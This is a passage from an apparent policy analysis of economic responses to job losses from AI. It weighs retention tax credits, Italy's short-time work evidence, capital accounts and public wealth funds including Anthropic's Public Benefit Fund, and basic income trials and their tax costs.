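| 980 | 20 | $5 million | $250,000 |

For comparison, the bookkeeper earning $60,000 could get about $17,300 in unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Saving her job is worth more than that to the economy, because she keeps producing and paying taxes, but $50,000 a year is five-sixths of her salary.

A $5,000 credit also changes a firm's decision only when the choice is close. The credit makes it worthwhile to keep the bookkeeper at $60,000 if she would be worth $57,000 to the firm in a new role, but not if she would be worth $30,000.

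Government could reduce the waste by paying only for jobs above a threshold. If the firm with 1,000 workers got nothing for the first 850, the credit would cost $750,000, or $7,500 for each of the 100 jobs saved. But government doesn't know how many workers each firm would have kept without the credit. A firm in worse trouble that could keep 800 workers instead of 700 would get nothing under this rule, so the credit would give it no reason to keep the extra 100.

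### The pandemic tax credit

The United States has already tried a large retention credit. In March 2020 Congress created the Employee Retention Credit to encourage employers to keep paying staff during the pandemic. At first, an employer qualified only if a government order had suspended its business or its sales had fallen by more than half. Congress later loosened the rules and made some of the changes retroactive.

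The credit had cost about $283 billion by June 2025, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026). That was more than triple the estimate when Congress extended the program in 2021, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026). Employers could get the money quickly by holding back payroll taxes, but most didn't. About 83% of the refunds went out in 2022 or later, well after unemployment had returned to its earlier level. Some firms may have kept workers in 2020 because they expected a refund, but firms that first heard of the credit from a salesman in 2023 can't have done so.

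Promoters persuaded many employers to file doubtful claims. Until July 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no specific power to fine employers for mistaken claims to payroll tax credits, so it would usually just deny a claim it caught in time. The agency stopped processing new claims in September 2023. It later reviewed about a million claims and concluded that the "vast majority" showed some risk of being improper, according to Kiplinger's *What's Happening With the Employee Retention Credit and the IRS?*. The Treasury's inspector general estimated that one change in how the IRS checked claims had led to $2 billion in wrong payments, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*.

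Nobody knows how much of the $283 billion went to firms that didn't qualify, because the IRS never completed the estimate the law requires. GAO blames complicated rules, paper forms and tax returns that lacked the facts needed to check a claim.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of fraud, but its version could be even harder to check than a credit based on falling sales, which show up in a firm's accounts. People could disagree about whether a bookkeeper's role has changed substantially, and a firm could give her a new title and claim the money. Officials could ask for evidence such as completed training or a change in her daily tasks, but small firms might then find the credit too much trouble.

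### What Italy learned from paying firms to keep workers

The best evidence on whether such payments save jobs comes from short-time work, in which the government replaces part of the pay employees lose when their firm cuts their hours. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Landais and Giupponi, 2018) studies Italy's main program during and after the 2008 financial crisis. The program replaced about 80% of lost pay, up to a limit, usually for a year. In 2013, almost 5% of Italian workers were on short-time work, at a cost of about 0.5% of GDP.

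Because of how officials had interpreted the law in the 1970s, some firms could join the program while others in the same narrow industry could not. Firms also had to be above a certain size. Landais and Giupponi used these differences to estimate what would have happened without the subsidy. Firms that took part cut hours per employee by 40% and had roughly 40% more employees than they would otherwise have had. The program also made firms more likely to survive.

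This effect is large, and it helped firms whose problems were temporary. A business that is short of cash may dismiss people it will need again in a year, and the subsidy prevents that. But Italy went into a second recession, and many firms' problems lasted. The least productive quarter of firms were almost four times as likely to take the subsidy as the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers at the unproductive firms that took it were no better off than people laid off by similar firms. Workers at productive firms did benefit in the long run.

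The subsidy also hurt other businesses. Where more people were on short-time work, firms outside the program hired fewer workers and local productivity grew more slowly. Landais and Giupponi estimate that without the program, Italian unemployment would have been almost two percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would have been about 2% higher.

Avoiding two points of unemployment may justify that drawback in a slump. The case is weaker for the kind of change Anthropic calls enduring, because the workers eventually lose their jobs anyway and better firms go without them in the meantime. Shorter hours also make sense only if the old work will return. A bookkeeper whose tasks are now done by software needs a different job, so Anthropic has good reason to require a new role.

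That requirement might attract stronger firms than Italy's program did, since a failing business is less likely to create new jobs. But such a business might still qualify by buying a few chatbot subscriptions and rewriting its job descriptions. Italian firms paid only 3–4.5% of the subsidy. Bocconi University reports that the researchers suggest making firms pay a larger share to discourage those with little hope of recovery.

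### Who could get around the rules

Anthropic's argument about a firm that slows down alone also applies to a country. If a US accounting firm must keep its bookkeepers for three more years, its clients can go to a firm in Dublin that uses AI freely. A nursing home faces much less foreign competition. Rules on the pace of job cuts would be most costly in the office work that AI affects most, because clients can buy much of it from abroad. Amodei suggests that democracies coordinate their policies on jobs, which would help only if the main competitors took part. A credit avoids this problem because it lowers the cost of keeping people instead of raising the cost of letting them go.

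New American firms could also escape a limit on layoffs, because a startup that has never employed a bookkeeper has none to lay off. A tax on its use of AI would still affect it. Amodei expects startups to outcompete firms that adopt AI slowly. A rule that held back only older firms might help startups do this, and the same jobs might still be lost.

If the rules covered only layoffs caused by AI, officials would have to establish the cause. Firms that now readily attribute their job cuts to AI would start to blame a lost client or high interest rates. The old program for workers displaced by trade had the same problem. Lehr and Restrepo call its certification process costly, noisy and subjective. They cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of pay that workers lost to trade.

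A rule covering every large layoff, whatever its cause, would be simpler. Federal law already requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, although Anthropic cites an audit of that law as an example of employers not complying. Longer notice would give people more time to look for work and would be easier to enforce than a cap. A cap on all layoffs could bankrupt a firm that had lost its main customer, putting everyone there out of work.

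Both proposals also protect people who already have jobs, while the clearest warning signs concern young people whom firms aren't hiring. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces nobody, it will be 27% smaller after three years without laying anyone off. It would comply with almost any limit on dismissals and might collect a retention credit for everyone who remained. Firms that expect trouble when they dismiss people may also be more reluctant to hire beginners. Government could reduce this problem by requiring firms that claim the credit to keep hiring trainees, but it would then have another rule to check.

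### What a trial could show

A trial paid for by the research fund could measure how many jobs a retention credit saves, which largely determines whether the credit is worthwhile. Suppose firms normally keep 90% of the workers in certain exposed jobs for a year, and paying them $5,000 for each worker kept raises this to 93%. If each firm has ten such workers whose outcomes are slightly correlated, the trial would need about 200 firms with the payment and 200 without, according to the formula in the section on the research fund. The payments would cost about $9 million a year, so the fund could afford a two-year trial. With a three-point effect, each saved job would cost about $155,000.

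Researchers could follow the workers after the payments ended to see whether their new roles lasted, and check whether the firms hired fewer beginners. The researchers would have to recruit firms before managers had decided on layoffs, and even then the firms that volunteered might not be the ones planning the largest job cuts. A carefully audited trial with 400 firms couldn't show how much fraud a national program would attract.

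Some of the gains might come at other people's expense, as in a trial of training, because an accounting firm with the credit could win clients from one without it. Offering the credit to every accounting firm in some towns and none in others would solve part of this problem, but firms with the credit could still win clients from rivals in other towns.

To study a limit on layoffs, researchers would have to wait for a state to pass one. They could then compare firms just above and just below the size at which it applied, much as Landais and Giupponi did with Italy's size threshold. This could show whether the limit delayed layoffs. But it couldn't test Anthropic's claim that a uniform rule would work better, because smaller firms, exempt from the limit, could still take customers from larger ones.

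## Giving people a share in AI companies

Retention credits, insurance and training are meant to keep people earning wages or to replace the wages they lose. Owning shares gives people another source of income. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, people who own part of those companies get some of it back. The capital accounts in Anthropic's framework are a small version of this, and public wealth funds are a bigger one.

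### The accounts that already exist

Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, in its 2025 tax law. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Older children can also have an account, but without the government's $1,000. Families, employers and others can contribute up to $5,000 a year in total. The computer company founder Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to about 25 million children, most of them too old for the Treasury's deposit.

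The money has to go into low-fee funds that track a broad index of mostly American shares, and the law rules out funds that follow a single industry. In general, nobody can withdraw money until the year the child turns 18, which is 2043 for the first children with the $1,000 deposit. After that, the account works much like a retirement account. Early withdrawals are taxed and often carry a penalty, which people can avoid by spending the money on college.

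Anthropic proposes opening the accounts to workers as well as children, letting workers withdraw money to pay for retraining, and allowing the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic points out that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies."

That description was already a little misleading in June, because any broad American index fund owns shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. It was true of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both private. Index funds have been able to buy Anthropic's shares since its share sale in November, but at first they will hold very few, because index providers usually count only the shares that are free to trade. Anthropic and its existing owners sold 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the total. If all American shares are worth $70 trillion, a child with $1,000 in an index fund would own about $1.30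 of Anthropic, or about $21 if the index counted every Anthropic share.

### How much difference time makes

A capital account grows slowly at first. The table shows how $1,000 grows at 7% a year, and its value in today's dollars if prices rose by 3% a year.

| Years | Value of the account | Value in today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,400 | $1,210 |
| 10 | $1,970 | $1,460 |
| 18 | $3,380 | $1,990 |
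| 40 | $14,970 | $4,590 |

If the bookkeeper on $60,000 a year got an account today and lost her job in five years, she would have $1,400. That is little more than a week's pay, or about a tenth of the $13,000 that an average training course costs. To cover the course, the account would have to start with about $9,300. Giving that much to all 170 million people in the US labor force would cost $1.6 trillion. Anthropic is therefore right that the accounts can't do much about job losses in the next few years, even if people are allowed to withdraw money for retraining.

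The value of a newborn's account at 18 depends mostly on what the family adds. With the $1,000 deposit alone, the account grows to about $3,400. If the parents also put in $1,000 a year, it grows to about $37,000, and if they put in the full $5,000 a year, about $173,000. So the accounts, which Anthropic recommends as a way to share the gains from AI, could widen the gap between rich and poor children. Larger public deposits for children from poorer families would reduce this problem but cost more.

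### The risk of owning one industry

A reasonable argument for holding AI shares in particular is that they are a kind of insurance against AI. If AI replaces the bookkeeper, the companies that make it are probably doing well, so their shares may be worth more just when she needs the money. A fund that covers the whole market would also gain, but by less.

The account has to be big for the insurance to matter. If the bookkeeper had $1,000 in AI shares and they tripled, she would gain $2,000, but moving from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 job would cost her $15,000 a year. She would have needed $7,500 in the account to cover just the first year's loss.

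The insurance could also fail. AI companies might compete so hard on price that most of the benefit goes to their customers, such as the accounting firm that no longer pays her. AI could then displace millions of people without making its owners rich. Or the profits might go to a company that didn't exist when she chose her shares.

Shares in AI companies can also fall when jobs are getting scarcer, as they did in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and US employers cut jobs in November. Anthropic went public during this period. Its shares rose from the $83 offer price to just over $97 on the first day, while US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Zinner's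 *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that they fell to $88.91 the next day. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*.

After falling by a quarter, shares have to rise by a third to recover, which takes more than four years at 7% a year. That matters little to a newborn, who has 18 years to make up the loss, but a worker who loses her job during the fall and needs the money for a course can't wait that long. Concentrated shares suit people who won't touch the money for decades, so they are a poor match for the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which lets people withdraw money for retraining they might need next year.

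Congress could deal with some of this by limiting AI shares to, say, 10% of an account. The same fall would then reduce the account by 2.5%. Congress could also require a fund that holds many AI companies, so that nobody's savings depend on Anthropic or OpenAI alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this change because it would let federal accounts buy its shares. The effect on its share price would be tiny. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so the Treasury would deposit $3.6 billion a year at $1,000 per child. A tenth of that is $360 million, and Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. The political effect could be larger, because millions of families with AI shares in their children's accounts would have a reason to oppose a tax on AI companies.

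### What trials of seeded accounts have found

Oklahoma has run the best-known trial. In 2007, researchers led by Michael Sherraden of Washington University in St. Louis drew a random sample of newborns from the state's birth records, and about 2,700 families took part. Half of the children, chosen by lottery, got an account in the state's college savings plan with $1,000 in it, and the other half got nothing.

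By the time the children were about four, mothers in the group with accounts reported somewhat better social and emotional development in their children, mainly in poorer families. They were also more likely to keep expecting their child to go to college. None of the families had spent any of the $1,000 by then, so the account must have worked by changing how parents thought or behaved. The result is encouraging for such a cheap program, but parents' reports about their own children are weak evidence.

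The trial's results on saving are less encouraging. Nearly all families received the automatic deposits, but only about one in six opened a second account of their own, even though the researchers offered extra money to those who did. The children turned 18 in 2025, so it is too early to know whether more of them will finish college or earn more.

These findings are weak evidence about adults. A trial in Tulsa, also in Oklahoma, is closer to what Anthropic has in mind for workers. Starting in 1998, low-income adults could save in an account for three years, and the program added one or two dollars for each dollar they withdrew for an approved purpose, such as a course or a first home. Ten years later, people who had been offered the account were no more likely to own a home than the comparison group, but were somewhat more likely to have enrolled in a course. Participants had to save their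 own money first, which people who have just lost a job can rarely do.

People easily lose track of small accounts, as happened in Britain. From 2005 the government gave most children born between September 2002 and the start of 2011 vouchers of at least £250, and it opened an account itself if the parents didn't. In 2024 the tax office said that more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their money, an average of about £2,200 each. A worker with separate accounts from a former employer, a state and the federal government could also lose track of them.

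The research fund could pay for a better test with workers. Giving $10,000 each to 1,000 office workers in jobs exposed to AI would cost $10 million, which is within the usual size of a grant. Some workers could spend the money only on training, while others could spend it on anything, but only after losing their job. The test would show whether having an account makes people retrain sooner, and whether the restriction helps them or only frustrates them. It couldn't show how owning shares from birth affects people.

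### Alaska's dividend

A government can also own the shares itself and pay everyone from the returns. Alaska has done something like this for more than 40 years. In 1976 its voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The fund invests the money around the world and is now worth more than $80 billion.

Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The first was $1,000. The largest, in 2022, was $3,284, which included a one-time payment for energy costs. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 again, which after inflation bought less than a third of what the first one did. It went to roughly 600,000 people and cost the state about $600 million, less than 1% of the fund.

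The dividend is small compared with the fund because most of the money the state takes out each year now pays for schools, roads and other government spending. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend needs approval every year like any other spending. An older formula, still in the law, would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025.

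Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend without a work requirement, and no politician has dared to abolish it. Alaskans own the fund together, but none of them has a fixed claim on it. A capital account does provide such a claim, because the holder legally owns the money. However, the holder bears the risk of a bad market alone, while a public fund can spread that risk over many years.

The United States would also need a fund of about $37 trillion to pay what Alaska pays, because Alaska's fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident.

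### Sanders, Altman and Trump

Within a few days in June 2026, three people who seldom agree supported giving the public a share in AI companies. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and hold the shares in a public wealth fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked to meet him. According to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman told Sanders that he also wants the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. On Friday of the same week, President Trump described an arrangement in which "the American people can benefit from the success of AI."

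Sanders has the most developed plan. He released the text of his bill on 18 June, and it would tax AI companies and use the money for dividend payments, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company can pay such a tax by issuing new shares instead of spending cash. If it has 100 shares and issues 100 new ones to the government, the government owns half of it, and someone who owned 10% now owns 5%.

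Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion (Cameron, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026). If that is half of the companies' value, they are worth $14 trillion together. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth less than $3 trillion, so the plan must also cover much larger and older technology companies.

$7 trillion divided among 340 million people is about $20,600 each. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, as a cautious endowment might, and none of that went to housing or other needs, each person would receive about $820. This is close to what Alaska paid in 2025. A family of four would get about $3,300 a year, which would help but would not be enough to live on.

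Sanders points out that more than 100 such funds already exist, from Norway to Alaska. Cameron replies that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for those funds. One difference is that Alaska owned the land its oil came from, so it could collect royalties in cash and buy thousands of investments elsewhere. Sanders's fund would start with shares that private investors now own, all in one industry. To pay dividends, it would have to rely on dividends from the companies or sell shares, and selling a lot of them at once would push down the price of the rest.

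A government that owns half of an industry also has a conflict of interest. A safety rule that delayed a new model would lower the value of the public's shares and perhaps everyone's next payment, so officials might regulate the companies less strictly. A president could also use the shares to make a company do what he wants. A fund could hold shares without votes, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, which would deal with the second danger but not the first.

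David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the whole idea, calling Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warning against nationalization, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Another objection is that if the government can take half of a company once it succeeds, investors will pay less for shares in the next one. How much less depends on whether they believe it will happen only once.

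Trump's idea was much vaguer. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it, but he named no percentage and didn't say whether people would receive any money. His administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025, but the government owns those shares and doesn't pay citizens when their value rises.

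Altman was also vague, telling Sanders what share he considers too large but not what share he would accept. OpenAI is unusual in that its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the shares when the company reorganized as a for-profit in October 2025. The foundation can spend the proceeds on causes it chooses, but the public has no claim on the foundation.

Elon Musk made a simpler promise in October, to give one share of his company SpaceX "to every kid in America" next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

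| Proposal | Who would own the shares | Who would decide what happens to them | Who would be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Each account holder | The account holder, within limits set by Congress | The account holder |
| Sanders | A federal fund, with 50% of each company | The fund's managers and Congress | The public, through dividends and public spending |
| Altman | The public, with less than 50% | Not specified | Not specified |
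| Trump | Not specified | Not specified | "The American people" |
| Musk | Each child, with one share | The child's family | The child |

Anthropic's accounts would give people the strongest claim but probably the smallest amount, at least at first. Sanders's plan would raise far more by taking it from the current owners, but later Congresses could spend it on something else, as Alaska's legislature did. Anthropic hasn't endorsed a fund of this kind and lists it only as an option for Tier 3. By then, the shares might cost the public much more.

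### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed publicly to sell shares, Anthropic announced its own plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline, the board may add another 2%.

The new fund is separate from the research fund, but Anthropic connects the two by giving job loss as an example of what the new fund could work on. Anthropic also writes that "bolder approaches may be needed" beyond the money already committed. The new fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, which could include displaced workers.

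*Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes 5% of the company worth about $75 billion, or 375 times the $200 million research fund. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.6 trillion at the end of the first week of trading, which would make the same share worth $80 billion. Divided among about 7 million unemployed Americans, $75 billion would be more than $10,000 each. Alternatively, it could put about $1,000 in an account for every child in the country.

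The extra 2% steps could make the fund much larger. The table assumes a baseline of $1.5 trillion and counts each step as a 50% rise on the one before, which is one way to interpret the announcement.

| Value of Anthropic | Fund if the board adds nothing | Fund if the board adds 2% at every step |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75 trillion | $38 billion (5%) | $38 billion (5%) |
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion (5%) | $75 billion (5%) |
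| $2.25 trillion | $113 billion (5%) | $158 billion (7%) |
| $3.4 trillion | $169 billion (5%) | $304 billion (9%) |

If the baseline were the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, the company would have passed the first step when it went public, and the board could now raise the fund's share to 7%, or $105 billion.

Stockholders had to approve the plan. By 26 October they had not done so, and Anthropic had not decided who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund*. Public reports don't make clear whether stockholders have approved it since. Approval should be easy to get if the co-founders want it, because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters from the time of the share sale, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

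### A gift or a promise

On a generous reading, Anthropic has committed a far larger sum than in its earlier pledges. Few companies set aside a twentieth of their shares for the public. Other stockholders will each own a smaller part of the company once the shares go to someone else. Because the fund holds shares, it would be worth most if AI made Anthropic extremely profitable, which is when people displaced by AI might most need help. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

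Anthropic's board may also be more willing to add the extra 2% than a board chosen by investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the seven directors.

One reason for skepticism about the fund is that Anthropic will own all of it. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as a new entity within the company. A company that moves its own shares into a subsidiary hasn't paid anybody. Accountants don't count such shares among the company's assets, and the public gets something only when the fund sells them or gives them away. Anthropic hasn't said when that will start or how much it will distribute each year.

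Anthropic says it chose this structure over a charity so it could more easily switch between kinds of giving. That is a fair reason, since US law restricts how charities spend money and how much of one company a private foundation can own. But those restrictions also protect the public. A charity can't hand its assets back to the donor, and a private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investments every year. OpenAI's foundation is close to OpenAI, but it is at least a separate nonprofit.

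The trust offers only partial protection. It picks three directors by itself, but a seventh, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't determine the directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly."

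It could become costly soon. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. That is almost as much as the fund's shares are worth. The company has plenty of cash after the share sale, but if its revenue fell short of expectations, it would have good reason to put off selling or giving away shares.

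As *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) points out, the announcement also came at a convenient time, just before the share sale and while the public was turning against AI. Sanders's bill would take ten times as large a share, so a voluntary 5% might look attractive to a company that expected Congress to act. The money is no less useful to whoever receives it, but lawmakers shouldn't treat the fund as a substitute for a policy, because nobody outside Anthropic can claim a payment from it.

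For now, the skeptical reading fits the published terms better, because Anthropic still makes every decision that matters. As with the research fund, it could change that by giving control to an independent body. It could also bind itself to a minimum payout. Paying out 5% a year, as a private foundation must, would be about $3.75 billion annually, nearly 19 times the whole research fund.

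## Basic income and the taxes to pay for it

A universal basic income is a fixed payment that the government has to fund every year, unlike a dividend from shares, which rises and falls with company profits. Amodei and Anthropic treat it as an option in case AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, and between them they mention taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI to pay for it.

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic suggests an amount. A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult is a useful example, because a large American trial has tested that amount.

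### Three years of cash in Texas and Illinois

The trial was a project of OpenResearch, which Futurism describes as a nonprofit of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Two local charities gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. A lottery decided who got which amount. Participants were 21 to 40 years old. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised a typical household's income by 40%.

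Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment lowered people's other income by about $1,800 a year. It reduced the share of people in the labor market by 4.1 percentage points and average work by one to two hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents. The household got $11,400 a year more than a comparison household, so it was still about $8,200 better off.

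The researchers found that people mostly didn't put the extra time to productive use. Leisure increased the most. Periods without work grew about 0.8 months longer, from an average of 7.8 months, but searching longer didn't lead to better jobs. People showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. The payments had no significant effect on education overall.

The cash transfers did improve people's material lives. Recipients spent at least $310 a month more, especially on food, rent and transportation, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?* reports that recipients also got more dental, specialist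 and hospital care. Stress and mental distress fell and access to food improved in the first year, but these gains faded in the second and third.

A drop of 5–6% in hours and earnings is moderate. It doesn't suggest that people will stop working if they get free money, or that they will use it to train for better jobs. The fading gains in well-being fit Amodei's view that money solves only part of the problem.

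### Whole villages in Kenya

In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in certain villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared these villages, after roughly two years, with others that got nothing. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

Villagers didn't work less overall, but they shifted hours from paid farm work to their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, mostly in retail, and their revenue after costs nearly doubled. Wages went up. The researchers found no clear rise in prices, but their estimates weren't precise enough to rule one out. People also reported much less depression.

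GiveDirectly tried two cheaper versions in other villages, paying either the same monthly amount for only two years or that two-year total as a lump sum. The lump sum did at least as much for local businesses as the 12-year promise, but less for mental health. The two-year payments did noticeably less for businesses than the 12-year promise, even though both groups had received about the same amount when they were compared. So people who expect the money to continue behave differently, which is a reason to be cautious about any short trial.

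TIME (2026) reports a more recent result from Kenya, where infant mortality fell by 48% in households that received cash from GiveDirectly. These households were very poor and got large one-time payments instead of a basic income, so the finding is weak evidence of how monthly payments would affect an American who has lost an office job. According to GiveDirectly, most long-term evidence on cash comes from programs that attach conditions to it, and its own ten-year follow-up in Kenya is still to come.

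### What pilots leave out

Basic income pilots give people the payment without the tax, so they don't measure how the tax would affect work. Suppose the government paid every adult $12,000 a year and covered the cost with a 20% tax on earnings. A bookkeeper earning $60,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $12,000 in tax. Her income would be the same as before, but she would keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar she earned, so she might work less.

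A trial with 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago also can't push up rents, though paying every tenant in those cities might. The Kenyan experiment is better for measuring such effects because it covered whole villages. But its money came from outside donors and made the villages richer as a group, while a national program would mostly move money from some Americans to others.

The length of the trial matters too. A 35-year-old who knows the payments will stop at 38 has good reason to keep her career going, but she might choose differently if they were permanent. In the American trial, the effect on earnings grew over the three years.

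The biggest gap in the evidence is how a basic income would work when jobs are scarce, which is the situation Amodei worries about. The American trial took place while pay for low-wage workers was rising fast, and in that kind of market an employer may struggle to replace somewho quits. When jobs are scarce, somebody else takes the job, as happens when unemployment benefits are extended, so a fall in people's willingness to work would matter much less in Tier 3. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) makes this argument for generous support in general. But everyone in the trial could also expect to find a job if they looked, so nobody knows how people would live on $1,000 a month without that prospect.

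Anthropic wants to fund longer pilots that pay people enough to live on, which would address the short length and small payments of earlier pilots. Paying every adult in a town would help show how a basic income affects local prices and customs, but paying 2,000 adults for three years would use more than a third of the research fund, and the pilot still wouldn't test the effects of the tax needed to fund a basic income.

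Economists also use models of the whole economy to fill these gaps. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) mention several that include the effects of basic income on work, and report that the models' results vary.

### What it would cost

The United States has about 265 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is roughly 60% of federal revenue in fiscal 2025, which was about $5.2 trillion. Dynan and colleagues consider paying each person $15,000 a year, which is still slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. They put the cost at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

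These totals overstate the burden somewhat, because many people would pay for their own benefit. The bookkeeper who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 in tax adds $12,000 to the cost of the program, though she neither gains nor loses. The government could instead reduce the payment by 20 cents for each dollar a person earns, so that it reached zero at $60,000. The program would look far cheaper, but everyone earning up to $60,000 would have the same income as under the tax.

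At 25% unemployment, paying $12,000 each to only the roughly 42 million people out of work would cost about $510 billion, less than a sixth of the cost of a universal payment. But officials would have to check who was out of work, and people would lose the money when they found a job. People who kept their jobs while their wages collapsed would get nothing, and some economists expect AI to do more harm by lowering wages than by causing unemployment.

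Some supporters would pay for basic income by abolishing other benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that this would shift money from poor people to middle-income people, and toward childless adults who are neither old nor disabled. The average retiree would lose heavily, since a $12,000 basic income is only about half the average Social Security pension.

### The shrinking labor tax base

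The government would need this money just when its main source of revenue was weakening. The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, such as profits, dividends and rising share prices. If AI moves income from workers to owners, each dollar of output brings in less tax.

Suppose the tax rate is 30% on labor income and 15% on capital income, and output starts at 100.

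| | Before | Labor's share falls | Labor's share falls and output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Tax from labor | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 21 | 42 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21% | 21% |

Output has to grow by only about 14% to make up for the lost revenue. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, uses a similar calculation to argue that the danger is remote. In its model, revenue would fall below the previous year's only if labor's share dropped from 57% to 52% in a single year. The tax base would keep weakening for a decade only if labor's share fell to about 21%.

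ITIF is probably right that total revenue would keep rising, but a government that must support millions of people without work needs more than that. In the last column of the table, revenue is 18 higher than before. If the rest of government still costs 24, the increase would cover a basic income of $1,000 a month, which would cost about 10 on this scale. But Dynan and colleagues point out that federal spending outside the largest benefit programs has roughly kept pace with the economy for decades. If all spending doubled along with output, it would reach 48, and the government would be 6 short before it paid any basic income.

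In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, labor's share is about 45% and output is up 32%. Revenue at the tax rates in the table would rise from 24 to about 29. Making up the losses of office workers and others in cognitive jobs would take about 12, so the extra revenue of about 5 would cover around 40% of them. Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Growth does create more income to tax in this scenario, but current rates would not collect enough to make up those losses.

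Dynan and colleagues make the same point with estimates for the federal budget. In their most disruptive scenario, all the extra income from AI goes to wealthy owners of capital, and they assume the government taxes it at about 15%. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be. If well-paid workers shared in the extra income and it were taxed at 25.9%, the average rate for the richest fifth of households, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The low rate on capital therefore nearly halves the reduction in debt.

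### Taxing capital gains

A capital gain is the rise in value of something a person owns, and the government usually taxes it only when the owner sells. Suppose an investor's AI shares rise from $1 million to $5 million. She owes no tax on the gain while she keeps them. If she dies before selling, her heirs can sell the shares immediately and owe no income tax on the $4 million gain.

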